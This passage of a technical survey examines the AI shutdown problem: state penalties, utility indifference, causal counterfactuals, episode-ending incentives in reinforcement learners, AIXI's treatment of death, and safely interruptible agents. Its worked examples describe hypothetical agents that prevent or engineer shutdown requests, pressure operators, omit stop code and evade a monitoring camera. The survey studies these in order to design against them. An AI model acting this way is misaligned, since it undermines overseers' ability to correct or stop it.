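A penalty that is too crude to rely on might still be worth adding to other safeguards. Conitzer makes this argument for a related measure, which is to give an AI the primary goal of being shut down, as a failsafe alongside whatever other techniques make its ordinary objective safe. He sees methods that discourage an AI from changing its surroundings as complementary, since they might stop it from doing anything drastic to get itself shut down. He also asks whether anyone could prove that the extra goal never makes a system less safe. Such a proof would let designers add the goal without first identifying every possible danger.

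No such proof is possible for a state penalty, because whether it helps depends on the other terms in the utility function. An agent with a shutdown reward of 9 and no penalty works honestly. If a designer adds a penalty of 3 as an extra safeguard, the request state is worth only 6. Honest work then yields 9.6 and preventing the request yields 9.8, so an agent that was safe now has a reason to avoid shutdown. A designer therefore can't add a state penalty without checking the other terms.

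The case for layers is stronger when the other layers make manipulation harder. Suppose the designer protects the button so well that preventing a request lowers the agent's utility by 1 instead of 0.2. The highest safe penalty then rises from 4 to 12. With a penalty of 3, the task could be worth up to 19, rather than 11, before the agent had a reason to interfere.

Conitzer's low-impact methods could help with the opposite problem, because a penalty for side effects could still apply after someone presses the button, when damage to the task no longer counts against the agent. If engineering the request lowered the agent's utility by 1 whether or not anybody pressed the button, the lowest safe penalty for having been asked would fall from 1.875 to 0.75.

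Soares and colleagues would put little trust in these margins, because a smarter-than-human agent might get around restrictions that seemed very solid to the people who built them. In the example, the agent loses 1 by preventing a request only until it thinks of a way to prevent one that loses it 0.01. The margins are more credible for an agent whose abilities the designer understands well and whose task is unlikely to change much in value.

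Even with reliable safeguards, the agent may gain a reason to engineer a shutdown request if its task loses value. With a penalty of 3 for having been asked and a deduction of 1 for engineering the request, the agent works honestly as long as its task is worth more than 7.75. If a setback reduces the task's value to 4, honest work yields 4.5 and engineering the request yields 7.5.

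## Compensation that adjusts itself

Fixed rewards and penalties fail because the task's value changes after the designer sets them. Under utility indifference, the agent recalculates the compensation from its current expectations, so that the value it expects after a shutdown request always equals the value it would expect without one.

Armstrong (2010), in the technical report *Utility indifference*, introduced the idea with a thought experiment in which someone holds a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first hint that it is turning against humanity. A very intelligent AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person first. But if the AI valued being blown up exactly as much as succeeding, it would have no reason to do so, and a plan that leaves the detonator alone has fewer ways to go wrong. The designers could create this indifference by hand if they knew how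 much utility the AI attached to defecting. But Armstrong points out that if they knew that, they would simply set it to zero or minus infinity. He wanted an adjustment that works on a utility function nobody fully understands.

### How the compensation works

Soares and colleagues built a version of this into their three-step model. If nobody presses the button, the agent's utility is U_N, as before. If somebody does, it is U_S + f(a1), where a1 is the agent's first action and f(a1) is the compensation:

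f(a1) = E[U_N | no request; a1] − E[U_S | request; a1]

E means the expected value, and the words after the bar give the cases to average over. So the agent takes the average task utility over the cases without a request and subtracts the average shutdown utility over the cases with one.

The first term is a bonus that compensates the agent for the work it gives up by shutting down, which removes its reason to prevent the request. The second is a penalty that cancels any utility the agent would get from the request state, which removes its reason to cause the request. If shutting down is worth 12 and the task is worth 10, f is −2, the same as the one state penalty that balanced the two branches exactly. The designer doesn't have to predict these values because f adjusts with them. If the task becomes worth 20, f becomes +8, and if it falls to 6, f becomes −6.

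The agent still complies after a request (Theorem 3). Like the state penalty, the compensation doesn't depend on the agent's second action, so U_S alone determines what the agent does then. This also lets the agent calculate f without circularity. Although f depends on what the agent will do after a request, which depends on U, which contains f, the agent can work out its second action first and then calculate f.

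Theorem 4 concerns the first choice. After a request, the agent expects

E[U_S | request] + E[U_N | no request] − E[U_S | request] = E[U_N | no request].

Without a request, the agent also expects E[U_N | no request]. The total therefore doesn't depend on how likely the request is, and the agent chooses its first action to maximize expected task utility in the cases without a request.

In the running example, honest work is worth 10. Preventing the request is worth 9.8, because it takes 0.2 away from the value of the work. Engineering the request is worth 9 whether the request comes (12 − 3 = 9) or not. The agent therefore works honestly, and would do so even if the manipulation lowered its task utility by only a millionth.

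The compensation also removes the incentive for sabotage. Damage to the task now counts whether or not anybody presses the button, so the earlier act of sabotage is worth −40 either way.

Theorem 5 restates the result in terms of behaviour. Until the agent learns whether the button has been pressed, it acts exactly like a U_N maximiser that believes nobody will press it. The agent can correctly put the chance of a press at 10 per cent, but that estimate has no effect on what it does.

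### Pressing the button on bad news

According to Theorem 4, the agent ranks first actions by how well the task goes when nobody presses the button. The agent can improve this measure without getting better at the task, by making sure that somebody presses the button whenever the task goes badly.

Soares and colleagues show this with a coin toss. The agent gets a utility of 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected utility is 5 if it just watches. But it could build an arm that presses the shutdown button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected task utility given no shutdown request is 10, and the compensation makes a shutdown request worth 10 as well.

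| First action | Heads | Tails | Calculated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the coin | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Build the arm | 10 | 10, after shutting down | 10 |

The arm doesn't affect the coin, which still lands tails half the time. The arm changes only which cases count towards the average. A school could raise its average exam mark in the same way by sending its weakest pupils home on exam day.

The agent has no reason to make requests more or less common overall, because f balances the two branches on average. But it has a strong reason to care when they come. Carrying on after tails would be worth 0, while shutting down is worth the average of the unpressed cases, which contain only heads if every tails leads to a request. So the agent engineers the request again, this time only after tails.

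In this example the operators lose nothing, because tails was worth nothing. Suppose tails is worth 4 instead. Watching has an expected utility of 7 and the arm still has a calculated value of 10, so the agent builds it. Its operators now get work worth 10 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 5 instead of 7. The agent would build the arm even if it reduced the value of heads from 10 to 8.

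The same calculation makes unlikely gambles attractive. Suppose the agent can choose between a safe project worth 10 and a gamble that has a 1 per cent chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worth nothing. The gamble has an expected utility of 1. If the agent also builds a device that presses the button whenever it loses, the gamble's calculated value rises to 100, so the agent will take the gamble and switch itself off 99 times in 100.

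An agent that can't reach the button may have to frighten somebody into pressing it. Soares and colleagues warn that it could commit itself in advance to doing something destructive whenever its luck is bad. Suppose it sets up a mechanism that commits the earlier act of sabotage on tails, with a 95 per cent chance that the operators respond by pressing the button. Failed sabotage is worth −40, but it makes up only a small part of the cases without a request:

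(0.5 × 10 + 0.025 × (−40)) / 0.525 ≈ 7.6

This is more than the 5 from watching, so the agent sets up the mechanism. Unconditional sabotage was worth −40, but sabotage only after bad news mostly drops out of the calculation along with the bad news.

Good news causes the reverse problem. If an arm already presses the button on heads, the unpressed cases are all tails and the agent's calculated value is 0, so it gains 5 by removing the arm. The human equivalent of the arm is an operator who becomes alarmed when the agent's plans are going very well by the standards of U_N, which nobody trusts. Soares and colleagues note that the agent would have an incentive to change the operators so they no longer react that way.

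Soares and colleagues compare this to evidential decision theory, which ranks an act by how good the outcome is likely to be given that one has performed it, whether or not the act causes that outcome. A crude version might advise against seeing a doctor, because people who see doctors are more often ill. The philosopher David Lewis criticised the theory in 1981 as "an irrational policy of managing the news". The arm manages the news because an unpressed button becomes a sign of heads without making heads more likely. They thought counterfactual reasoning might fix the problem and left it to future work.

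### Machines that do not stop

They were less hopeful about another failure, which can happen without coins or arms. In their example, an agent is starting a construction project with heavy machinery and has to write the software that controls the machines. It could write the software so that the machines stop safely when somebody presses the shutdown button, but writing it this way takes a little time.

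Suppose the stop code reduces the task's value from 10 to 9.99. U_S gives 12 if everything halts after a request and −1,000 if the machines keep running.

| | With stop code | Without stop code |
|---|---|---|
| Task utility if no request comes | 9.99 | 10 |
| Shutdown utility after a request | 12 | −1,000 |
| Compensation | −2.01 | 1,010 |
| Total after a request | 9.99 | 10 |

By Theorem 6, the agent leaves the code out however small the saving and however terrible the result after a shutdown request. Making U_S stricter only increases the compensation by the same amount.

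According to Arbital, Yudkowsky and Fallenstein found the equivalent flaw in Armstrong's first proposal. The article's resulting rule is "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function." The penalty term is −E[U_S], so anything that makes shutdown go worse increases the compensation, and U_S drops out of the agent's planning. An agent that rewrites its own code has no reason to keep the part that shuts it down.

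An indifferent agent has no reason to keep a working button, so even a slight benefit from removing it would be enough for the agent to do so. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) suggests that the agent might find another use for the button's parts or computing resources. Indifference would be harmless here if keeping the button working never took resources the agent could use elsewhere.

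The failure follows from the designers' own demand. They wanted the agent to do its task as well as possible until a request comes, and a pure U_N maximiser would skip the stop code. They also wanted every machine it builds to obey shutdown, which takes effort that does nothing for U_N. Soares and colleagues ask how much effort the agent should be willing to put into this but give no figure. They reject "at all costs" because the agent might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

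### Requests the agent could not have arranged

The arm works because the agent controls what an unpressed button is evidence for. Early repairs tried to stop the agent from controlling the probability of a press. Arbital describes a design that treats this probability as fixed at, say, 25 per cent. Suppose an asteroid has a 99 per cent chance of hitting the Earth. The agent resolves to press the button if and only if the asteroid hits, and then behaves as if this had cut the chance of a strike to 25 per cent. Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered using the true probability of a press, given whatever the agent decides to do. But the probability and the decision depend on each other, so there may be no stable answer.

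Their actual proposal used a causal counterfactual. The agent calculates what would happen if an outside force set the button to "pressed" or "not pressed" without changing anything earlier. If that force holds the button up, the coin still lands tails half the time, with or without an arm. Both actions are then worth 5, so the agent won't build the arm if doing so takes any effort.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, set out several ways to do this for agents that maximise reward. They call an event "unriggable" if nothing the agent does can change its probability, and "riggable" otherwise. Their example is a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at the door of a concert venue and later serves drinks to people wearing them. The robot loses 1 point of reward for asking to see somebody's ID. A human checks one attendee in a hundred, and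 the robot loses 1 point if the human finds that it got the wristband wrong. At the bar, it gains 1 point for serving somebody with a wristband and loses 1 for serving somebody without one.

Half the attendees are adults, and appearance correctly indicates whether someone is an adult for two-thirds of people. A robot rewarded only for its work at the door gives wristbands to those who look adult. When the reward also counts the drinks, that policy yields about 0.50 per attendee, but the robot gives everybody a wristband because doing so yields 0.99. This rigs the event on which its later reward depends, as the shutdown agent did with a fixed reward.

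One solution is to make the drinks reward depend on whether the customer *would* have a wristband if the robot had checked everybody's ID. The robot can't influence that, because it depends only on the customer's age. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this a policy counterfactual. It works well for wristbands but would be useless for a shutdown button, because the agent would respond to what its operators would have done in a hypothetical case rather than to what they actually do.

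Their causal counterfactual keeps the real event but counts only some of the cases. Roughly, a request or the absence of one counts only if it would have happened whatever the agent did. At the venue, the robot earns its drinks reward only for customers whom the human checked. It usually can't tell which customers those are, so it has to treat everyone properly. It gains nothing by handing a wristband to a teenager, because in the cases that count, the human takes the wristband away. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that if a request is certain whatever the agent does, the agent switches fully to its new reward, so people keep real control.

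The post *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* describes a version for the shutdown button. A hidden die roll decides whether the button works normally. On one rare result, a mechanism holds the button up however hard anybody pushes, and on another, equally rare, a mechanism forces it down. The agent's utility function counts only these two cases, using U_N when the button is held up and U_S when it is forced down. In both cases, pushing the button, guarding it or persuading somebody else to push it has no effect. The agent can see whether the button went down but not why, so it also shuts down when its operators press the button normally.

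This removes the coin failure. In the cases that count towards the task, the arm pushes against a button that won't move, and the agent gets 10 for heads and 0 for tails as before. But the random event must be one the agent can't influence or predict. If the agent could make the button stick only after heads, it would be managing the news again. Armstrong had already recommended something like a quantum measurement in 2010, partly to keep the probability constant. He also noted that an agent that became certain of the result in advance might have to divide zero by zero to calculate its compensation.

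The die can also give the agent a reason to write the stop code for the heavy machinery, because U_S now enters with a plus sign. With equal weight on both kinds of case, writing the code is worth 0.5 × 9.99 + 0.5 × 12 ≈ 11, and leaving it out is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1,000) = −495. But equal weights would also lead the agent to abandon its entire task, worth 10, if that were the only way to keep the machines stoppable. The designer can give U_N more weight, but as that weight approaches 1, the design turns back into ordinary indifference. The designer still has to decide how much work the agent should give up for safe shutdown, a question Soares and colleagues left open.

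### What the rare cases leave out

The agent plans only for extremely unusual cases, so it can behave badly in all the others. For example, the button might not move when the operators try to press it. *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* supposes that they would then try to shut the AI down by other means, such as bombs. That would threaten the task, so although the design removes the incentive to interfere with the button, the agent still has a reason to prevent such attempts in advance, for instance by manipulating its operators psychologically.

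Armstrong later accepted a similar criticism of his original design, in which a shutdown request has no effect in rare cases because of a random failure. His survey of these methods, *All the indifference designs*, explains that the agent should compare being switched off with a world where nobody wanted to switch it off. His design instead compares it with a world where people tried and failed, and they may behave very differently there. Telling operators to use only the button would solve this in theory, but the post about the two problems calls that brittle and unrealistic.

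The agent also makes bad bets. In nearly every real case, the button goes down when somebody presses it, but in the cases the agent cares about, a die roll has already determined whether the button goes down, regardless of what the operators do. The agent therefore bets as if people pressing the button were unrelated to the button going down, and anybody with ordinary beliefs can win money from it.

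The 2015 formula has a cruder form of this weakness. Suppose the agent can take a bet that gains 1 if nobody presses the button and loses 1,000 if somebody does. With a 10 per cent chance of a press, the bet is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −99.1. But the compensation makes up for any loss after a press, so the agent values the bet at +1 and accepts.

An agent that gambles poorly can lose whatever it controls, which may include its operators' money or equipment, and other people can exploit a predictable mistake. These risks weaken the argument, made by a commenter on the post *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, that one could live with such an agent because corrigible agents will probably be inefficient in some ways anyway.

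*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* argues that no better formula will avoid this. It shows that an agent cannot coherently and robustly satisfy two conditions at once. The first is a weak form of indifference to an event such as shutdown, which seems necessary for full indifference. The second is having sensible preferences between actions that don't change the event's probability, such as bets on it. These conditions might conflict because a bet that pays out after a shutdown makes shutdown more attractive to an agent that values the winnings. To stay indifferent, the agent must either ignore the winnings or receive compensation that cancels them, and either way it no longer judges bets sensibly.

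A designer may prefer an agent that makes bad bets to one that interferes with its off switch. Soares and colleagues also raised the possibility of abandoning utility maximisation altogether. Later proposals to train agents to have no preference about when they stop are a partial step in that direction.

### Other repairs

A simpler response to the coin is to calculate the compensation after the agent sees how it landed. Armstrong and O'Rourke give such a formula for an agent that switches reward functions at a set time. At the switch, the agent receives the most it could still have expected under the old reward, minus what it now expects under the new one. In the coin example, an agent that shuts down after tails would receive only the 0 it could still have earned, so the arm would gain it nothing. *Indifference and compensatory rewards* presents this difference in expected values as the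 common form of all the indifference methods.

Basing compensation on an average over the cases without a shutdown request lets the agent gain by influencing when it is asked, but calculating it after the request gives the agent a reason to avoid being asked at all. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* examines what it calls a very naive version, in which the agent receives whatever it would expect to earn once it has reached the button state. If reaching that state has already set the agent back, the compensation doesn't cover the loss. Suppose the operators interrupt the agent's work while they decide whether to press, which reduces the value of its task from 10 to 8. The agent gets 8 whether or not they press, but 10 if it keeps them out of the room. The same problem arises if it expects people to attack it for ignoring a request, because its prospects after the request are then worse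 than they would have been without one.

This formula also doesn't help with machines that don't stop. Before the changeover the agent acts only for its old reward, as Armstrong and O'Rourke intended, so it will do nothing to prepare for the new one. They also point out that the compensation is unstable, since an agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting it from its own code. They suggest making the compensation slightly larger, which gives the agent a small reason to keep it. A commenter on Armstrong's survey asked which indifference methods an AI would keep if it could remove them, and said they had not seen anyone address the question.

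Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, tried to fix the problem of successor agents by adding more correction terms, and supported the design with proofs and a simulated toy world. Whether it works is disputed. In the discussion of *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, one critic argues that before a shutdown request the agent still behaves as if it will pursue its task forever, so it has no reason to build successors that can be stopped. A defender replies that the simulated agent doesn't build unstoppable successors when it has the chance, and that anyone who doubts the result should find the bug. But the defender also calls the agent indifferent between stoppable and unstoppable subagents. If that is right, the simulation is limited evidence that the design works, because an indifferent agent may build stoppable successors in one toy world and unstoppable ones in another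 where stop code takes a little extra work.

The proposal divides the agent into subagents. The simplest version has two, and each can veto any action. The first pursues the ordinary task and plans as if something outside will hold the button up. The second aims for a safe shutdown and plans as if something will push the button down. Neither has a reason to influence the button, and the second should veto building a machine that would ignore it. The 2015 formula did not discourage the agent from building such machines.

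It has other difficulties. If no action gets past both vetoes, the agent falls back on a default such as doing nothing, so the subagent that wants a shutdown must somehow prefer useful work to idleness, or it will veto everything. It might also veto long-term investments because it is sure that a shutdown will come before they pay off. One commenter worries that the subagents would try to get rid of each other before anybody presses the button. The button itself is also poorly protected, because the second subagent assumes that a shutdown is coming anyway and wouldn't veto the button's removal. The button survives only because the first subagent sees no reason to remove it.

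*Stop button: towards a causal solution* applies the counterfactual to what the operators want instead of to the button. The agent's utility function rewards it for stopping in the case where its operators want to press the button, and for doing its task in the case where they don't. When it evaluates the second case, it assumes the operators have changed their minds, so it doesn't expect anyone to press the button. A commenter objects that the agent might lock every door that leads to the button and encase the button in heavy shielding. In this scenario, the operators want to shut the agent down for an ordinary reason, such as having seen something alarming, but its utility function counts only a wish that an outside intervention has put in their heads.

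## Reinforcement learners that end their own episodes

Unlike the agents in the designs so far, a reinforcement learner can have a shutdown reward that nobody chose. It usually learns in episodes, such as single games or trips through a maze, and collects a reward at each step until the episode ends. After that it collects nothing, so stopping is worth zero. An agent that expects its remaining rewards to total less than zero therefore does better by ending the episode.

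### The goal and the pit

Suppose a robot loses 1 point for each step it takes, because its designer wants it to hurry. A goal worth 10 points is 20 steps away, and a pit with a 5-point penalty is one step away. The episode ends when the robot reaches either one. The robot jumps into the pit because that gives a total of −1 − 5 = −6, while walking to the goal gives −20 + 10 = −10.

| Reward per step | Walk to the goal | Jump into the pit | Walk about for ever | What the robot does |
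|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −10 | −6 | Falls without limit | Jumps into the pit |
| −0.2 | 6 | −5.2 | Falls without limit | Walks to the goal |
| +1 | 30 | −4 | Grows without limit | Never ends the episode |

With a reward of +1 per step, the robot can beat the goal's total of 30 by wandering for 31 steps, and it can keep adding to its score after that. This comparison assumes that distant rewards count as much as immediate ones. Many learners discount the future, multiplying a reward by a factor below 1 for every step of delay. By entering the goal, the robot would give up later rewards worth 99 if the factor is 0.99, but only 9 if it is 0.9. It therefore stays out of the goal at 0.99 but enters at 0.9 to collect the goal's reward of 10.

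A learner can also avoid the end of an episode by pausing it. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, cites a program by Tom Murphy that learned to pause a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing.

The robot switches from the goal to the pit when the cost rises above about 0.79 a step, but this limit depends on the room. If the goal were 15 steps away, walking there at a cost of 1 a step would give −5, and the robot would ignore the pit. A designer who tested it only in small rooms would see it hurry to the goal every time, but it would jump into the pit in the first large room. Raising the penalty for the pit from 5 to more than 9 would make the robot walk to the goal in the large room too, as long as the designer knew about the pit.

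Teachers use a similar example to introduce reinforcement learning. Gao (2021), in *Lecture 18 Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, describes a robot on a grid of three rows and four columns, with one exit worth +1 and another worth −1. One move in five goes astray, so the robot can fall into the bad exit by accident. The best behaviour depends on the reward for each ordinary square:

- Below −1.6284, the robot generally heads for the nearest exit, even the bad one.
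- Between −0.4278 and −0.0850, it takes the shortest route to the good exit and risks an accident.
- At −0.04, it takes a longer and safer route.
- Between −0.0221 and 0, it takes no risk at all, even if it has to bump into a wall many times.
- Above 0, it avoids both exits.

A designer who changes only the cost per step therefore also changes how much danger the robot will accept.

The cost per step also affects whether the robot has a reason to seek or prevent shutdown. Suppose that pressing the off switch ends the episode with no further reward or penalty. At a cost of 1 per step, a robot d steps from the goal expects 10 − d from the rest of its trip. At 20 steps this is −10, so the robot has a reason to get somebody to press the switch. At 5 steps it is 5, so the robot has a reason to stop them. Theorem 2 applies at the beginning of the trip and Theorem 1 at the end, although the designer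 never set a shutdown reward.

### Short foresight

The robot in the pit example can see all the way to the goal. Suppose instead that it sees only 15 steps ahead, which is too short to reach the goal, and that each step gives a reward of −0.5. Walking to the goal would give a total of 0, which is better than the −5.5 from the pit. But the robot counts only the 15 steps, which total −7.5, so it jumps. If it saw just 5 steps ahead, it would count −2.5 and keep walking.

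*Toy model of the AI control problem* (2017) describes an animated version of a grid model by Armstrong in which something similar happens. A robot pushes boxes into a hole while a camera checks that it behaves as its designers intended, but its goal differs slightly from theirs. The robot looks further ahead the more times the program updates its table of expected rewards, because each update carries information about later rewards back one step.

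With no updates, the robot moves at random. After three, it crashes itself as quickly as it can to avoid losing too much reward. After six, it has learned to get one box into the hole, and the camera then turns it off. With much longer foresight, it works around the oversight and earns more reward than the designers intended.

So longer foresight stops the robot from destroying itself but doesn't make it safe. The robot that crashed itself and the one that evaded oversight had the same reward function and differed only in their ability to plan. A designer who saw the early crashes and trained the robot for longer would have stopped the crashes but left the incentive to evade oversight, which is harder to notice.

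### Adding a constant to every reward

The coffee robot chose the same route after its designer doubled the utility of every outcome and added 5 to each. In reinforcement learning, a designer who adds a constant usually adds it to the reward at every step, so the total added depends on how many steps the episode has.

If an episode lasts T steps, adding b to every reward raises the episode's total by b × T. When every episode lasts 20 steps, every total rises by 20b and the ranking stays the same. When the agent controls T, the change rewards it for making episodes longer (or shorter, if b is negative). Changing the robot's reward from −1 to −0.2 per step adds 0.8 per step. This raises the value of the 20-step walk by 16 and the value of the one-step jump by only 0.8, so the robot switches from jumping to walking.

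Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, however long the episodes are, because stopping is still worth zero and the agent's options keep the same ranking.

The designer can make the constant harmless again by continuing to add it to the reward after the robot has stopped. Suppose each episode lasts 100 steps and the robot gets the extra 0.8 on every step, even at the bottom of the pit. The totals for walking and jumping both rise by 80, so the robot still jumps. The size of the constant no longer affects the robot's choice, but the designer still has to decide what being in the pit is worth compared with walking.

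### Rewards that nobody meant as a price

The problem often arises by accident in imitation learning, where a system learns a task by copying an expert. In one common method, a second network called a discriminator estimates the probability, D, that a move came from the expert, and the learner gets more reward when D is higher. Engineers have used two formulas for this reward: −log(1 − D), which is always positive, and log(D), which is always negative. Neither has any obvious connection with how long an episode should last.

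*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) shows that a learner can earn more by avoiding the end of an episode than by finishing the task. In its example, a perfect discriminator gives a reward of R for an expert move and 0 for any other. A learner that has copied the expert up to the last move can finish and receive R. It can also alternate wrong and right moves forever, starting with a wrong one, which is worth γ/(1 − γ²) times as much, where γ is the discount factor. Looping is worth more than finishing if γ is above about 0.618, and about 50 times as much at 0.99, a typical value.

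The negative formula has the opposite effect, because the learner loses reward at every step and can limit the loss by ending the episode early. This works if completing the task is the only way to end the episode. Jena and colleagues therefore also tested small grid worlds with other endings. In one, the learner had to open a red door and then a blue one, but the episode ended when the blue door opened, whether or not the red door was open. In another, the learner could end the episode by touching lava. Learners with negative rewards settled on poor behaviour in the worlds with these shortcuts.

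They also tried fixing D at 0.5, so the learner lost the same amount at every step and received no information about what the expert did. In the simpler worlds, where the goal was the only exit, the learner still learned to complete the task. Anyone looking only at the success rate would have concluded that it had copied the expert. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests, makes the same point about evaluation and traces the bias to implementations that wrongly give the end state a value of zero. Two of its tests use three states. Every reward is +1 in one test and −1 in the other, so an algorithm biased towards ending or prolonging its episodes will do well on one test and badly on the other.

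An earlier fix was to learn a separate reward for the end state. Jena and colleagues found that this did not help much when an episode could end in several ways, since the learner might not tell the ending that completed the task from the others. They proposed a reward that is positive for expert-like moves and negative for the rest. Looping then earns no net reward, and a shortcut ends with a negative reward, while the expert's route ends with a positive one. Their argument assumes a perfect discriminator and an expert who never loops, but the proposed reward also did better in their experiments. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) also finds that heavy penalties may push a learner towards a shorter path that ends the episode without finishing the task.

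Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) had earlier met the problem in video games. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, they tested how well an agent would play if it were trained on curiosity alone, so they rewarded it for reaching situations it had failed to predict and never gave it the score. But an agent that receives a signal when an episode ends can also play well just by learning to stay alive. In Breakout, where the player keeps a ball in the air to knock out bricks, a reward of +1 for every step alive is enough to produce a high score. To rule this out, they removed the end-of-episode signal, so that dying was just a move to another situation and rewards continued afterwards.

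The agents still avoided dying. Death sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen so often that they could predict it well, so it offered little reward. In Breakout, it also restored the familiar wall of bricks. With the implicit zero removed, the agents' incentive to avoid dying depended on what came next, so they were still not neutral about it.

### Death in an idealised agent

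These agents were fairly simple, but *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) showed that a constant shift in rewards also affects a much more intelligent learner. The paper studies AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could carry out this calculation, so AIXI can't be built, but it is useful for proving things about very capable learners.

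AIXI's probabilities can add up to less than 1 because some of the programs it uses to make predictions stop producing output, and no algorithm can find and remove them all. If there are two possible observations, for example, it might assign a 60 per cent chance to one and 30 per cent to the other, leaving 10 per cent unassigned. Martin and colleagues interpret this 10 per cent as the chance that the agent dies. This is a natural way to model death, since an agent that receives no further observations can take no further actions. They prove that an agent maximising reward behaves as if death led to a state with zero reward for ever, even though no part of the agent explicitly represents this zero.

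If rewards run from 0 to 1, death is therefore the worst thing that can happen, and if they run from −1 to 0, it is the best. Martin and colleagues prove this for a version of the agent that already knows its environment. With rewards that are never negative, it avoids any action that would certainly kill it, provided that some other action is worth something. With rewards that are always negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. The two ranges differ only by a constant. Subtracting 1 from every reward lowers the value of everything except death. (Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards on purpose, to make an agent destroy itself once it is capable enough.)

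The result depends on interpreting missing probability as the chance of death, which Hutter himself later questioned. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) say they know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of dying. It could equally represent ignorance, since a program that stops making predictions has not predicted that the agent will die.

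In one example, an agent chooses 1 or 2 at each step and receives that number as its reward, but each choice of 2 has a one-half chance of ending the episode before the reward arrives. Rewards at the first step are weighted by one-half, and the weight halves with each later step. Always choosing 1 is worth 1 and always choosing 2 is worth 2/3, so the agent chooses 1. If the agent instead treats the one-half chance of ending as uncertainty about what happens next, and assumes it would then receive the worst reward it knows of, 1 per step, always choosing 2 is worth 4/3, so it chooses 2.

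The same cautious rule would stop an agent with rewards from −1 to 0 from preferring death, because it would fill the gap with −1 forever instead of zero. When the lowest possible reward is zero, the two interpretations give the same values. So the 2016 finding of self-preservation holds under either interpretation, while the finding of suicidal behavior depends on which one the designer builds in.

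Martin and colleagues also worked out how AIXI's estimate of its risk of dying changes as it survives. Suppose it initially gives equal probability to a safe environment and one with a 10 per cent chance of killing it at each step. Its estimate of the probability that the environment is dangerous falls to about 11 per cent after it survives 20 steps, and to about 0.5 per cent after 50. This happens even if the environment is dangerous, because the only observation that could correct the estimate is AIXI's own death, which it can't learn from. In general, its estimate of the chance of dying at the next step on the path it is on tends to zero, whatever the true chance.

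The agent may still believe that some actions would kill it. If it could jump off a cliff but never does, its survival gives it no evidence about whether jumping would be fatal. It becomes sure that it is immortal only by taking risks and surviving them.

This could make a self-preserving agent easier to switch off. In the fixed-reward example, an agent that put the chance of a shutdown request at 1 per cent had almost no reason to prevent one, and AIXI's estimate of the chance of shutdown falls a little every time a dangerous moment passes without one. But the agent's confidence that it won't be shut down would be unfounded, and it might rely on that confidence when deciding whether to take other risks.

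### Interruptions that do not count

A learner that takes account of what happens when it stops will develop a preference about stopping. Orseau and Armstrong looked for a way to prevent this. In their example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. This lowers the average reward for going outside from 1 to 0.5. Because the robot treats the human's interventions as part of its task, it learns to stay in and sort boxes, although its designer wanted it to go out.

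Orseau and Armstrong let the operator temporarily replace the robot's policy with another, such as standing still, rather than compensating the robot for each interruption as in utility indifference. The learning algorithm processes this as if the robot had decided to stand still. In a comment to Business Insider that appears in the World Economic Forum's *What if robots decide they want to take control?*, Orseau described this as making the agent believe that it chose to shut itself down.

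An agent is safely interruptible if interruptions have no lasting effect on what it learns. However often operators have stopped it, its own policy should approach the one that would be best if nobody ever stopped it again. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary, *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), contrasts safe interruptibility, which makes an agent indifferent to changes in its behaviour, with utility indifference, which makes it indifferent to changes in its goals.

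Whether an agent has this property depends on how its learning algorithm values the situation an action leads to. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, estimate how much reward each action will lead to in each situation. After every step, they adjust the estimate using the reward just received and the value of the new situation. Q-learning values the new situation by the best action available there, whether or not the agent takes it. Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next, so an interruption there lowers the estimate for the action that led to it.

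Orseau and Armstrong illustrate this with an agent that discounts future rewards by half at each step. If it stays where it is, it gets a reward of 0.9 per step, which is worth 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.225 + … = 1.8. It can instead take a route that gives a reward of 1 per step and is worth 2 without interruptions. At one place on this route, operators may interrupt the agent and make it take an action that gives no reward. If they do so at least half the time, the route is worth at most 1.75. Sarsa therefore learns to stay put, which avoids interruption. Q-learning still learns that the route is worth 2, because it ignores what the operators made the agent do.

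Orseau and Armstrong prove that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible. When somebody interrupts the agent, the modified algorithm updates its table as though the agent had chosen its own action. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker result for an ideal learner, similar to AIXI but with added exploration, that can cope with any deterministic computable environment. They offer this as a counterexample to the view that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist shutdown.

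The proofs require a learner to keep trying every action. Constant interruptions could prevent this, so a press of the button must sometimes have no effect. The chance that it works can rise towards certainty as training goes on. On the schedule in the proof for the ideal learner, it is about 86 per cent at step 1,000 and 93 per cent at step one million, so the button could still fail in an emergency. The results for Q-learning and Sarsa also assume that the agent can always get from any situation to any other, which excludes irreversible accidents and agents that can permanently disable their buttons.

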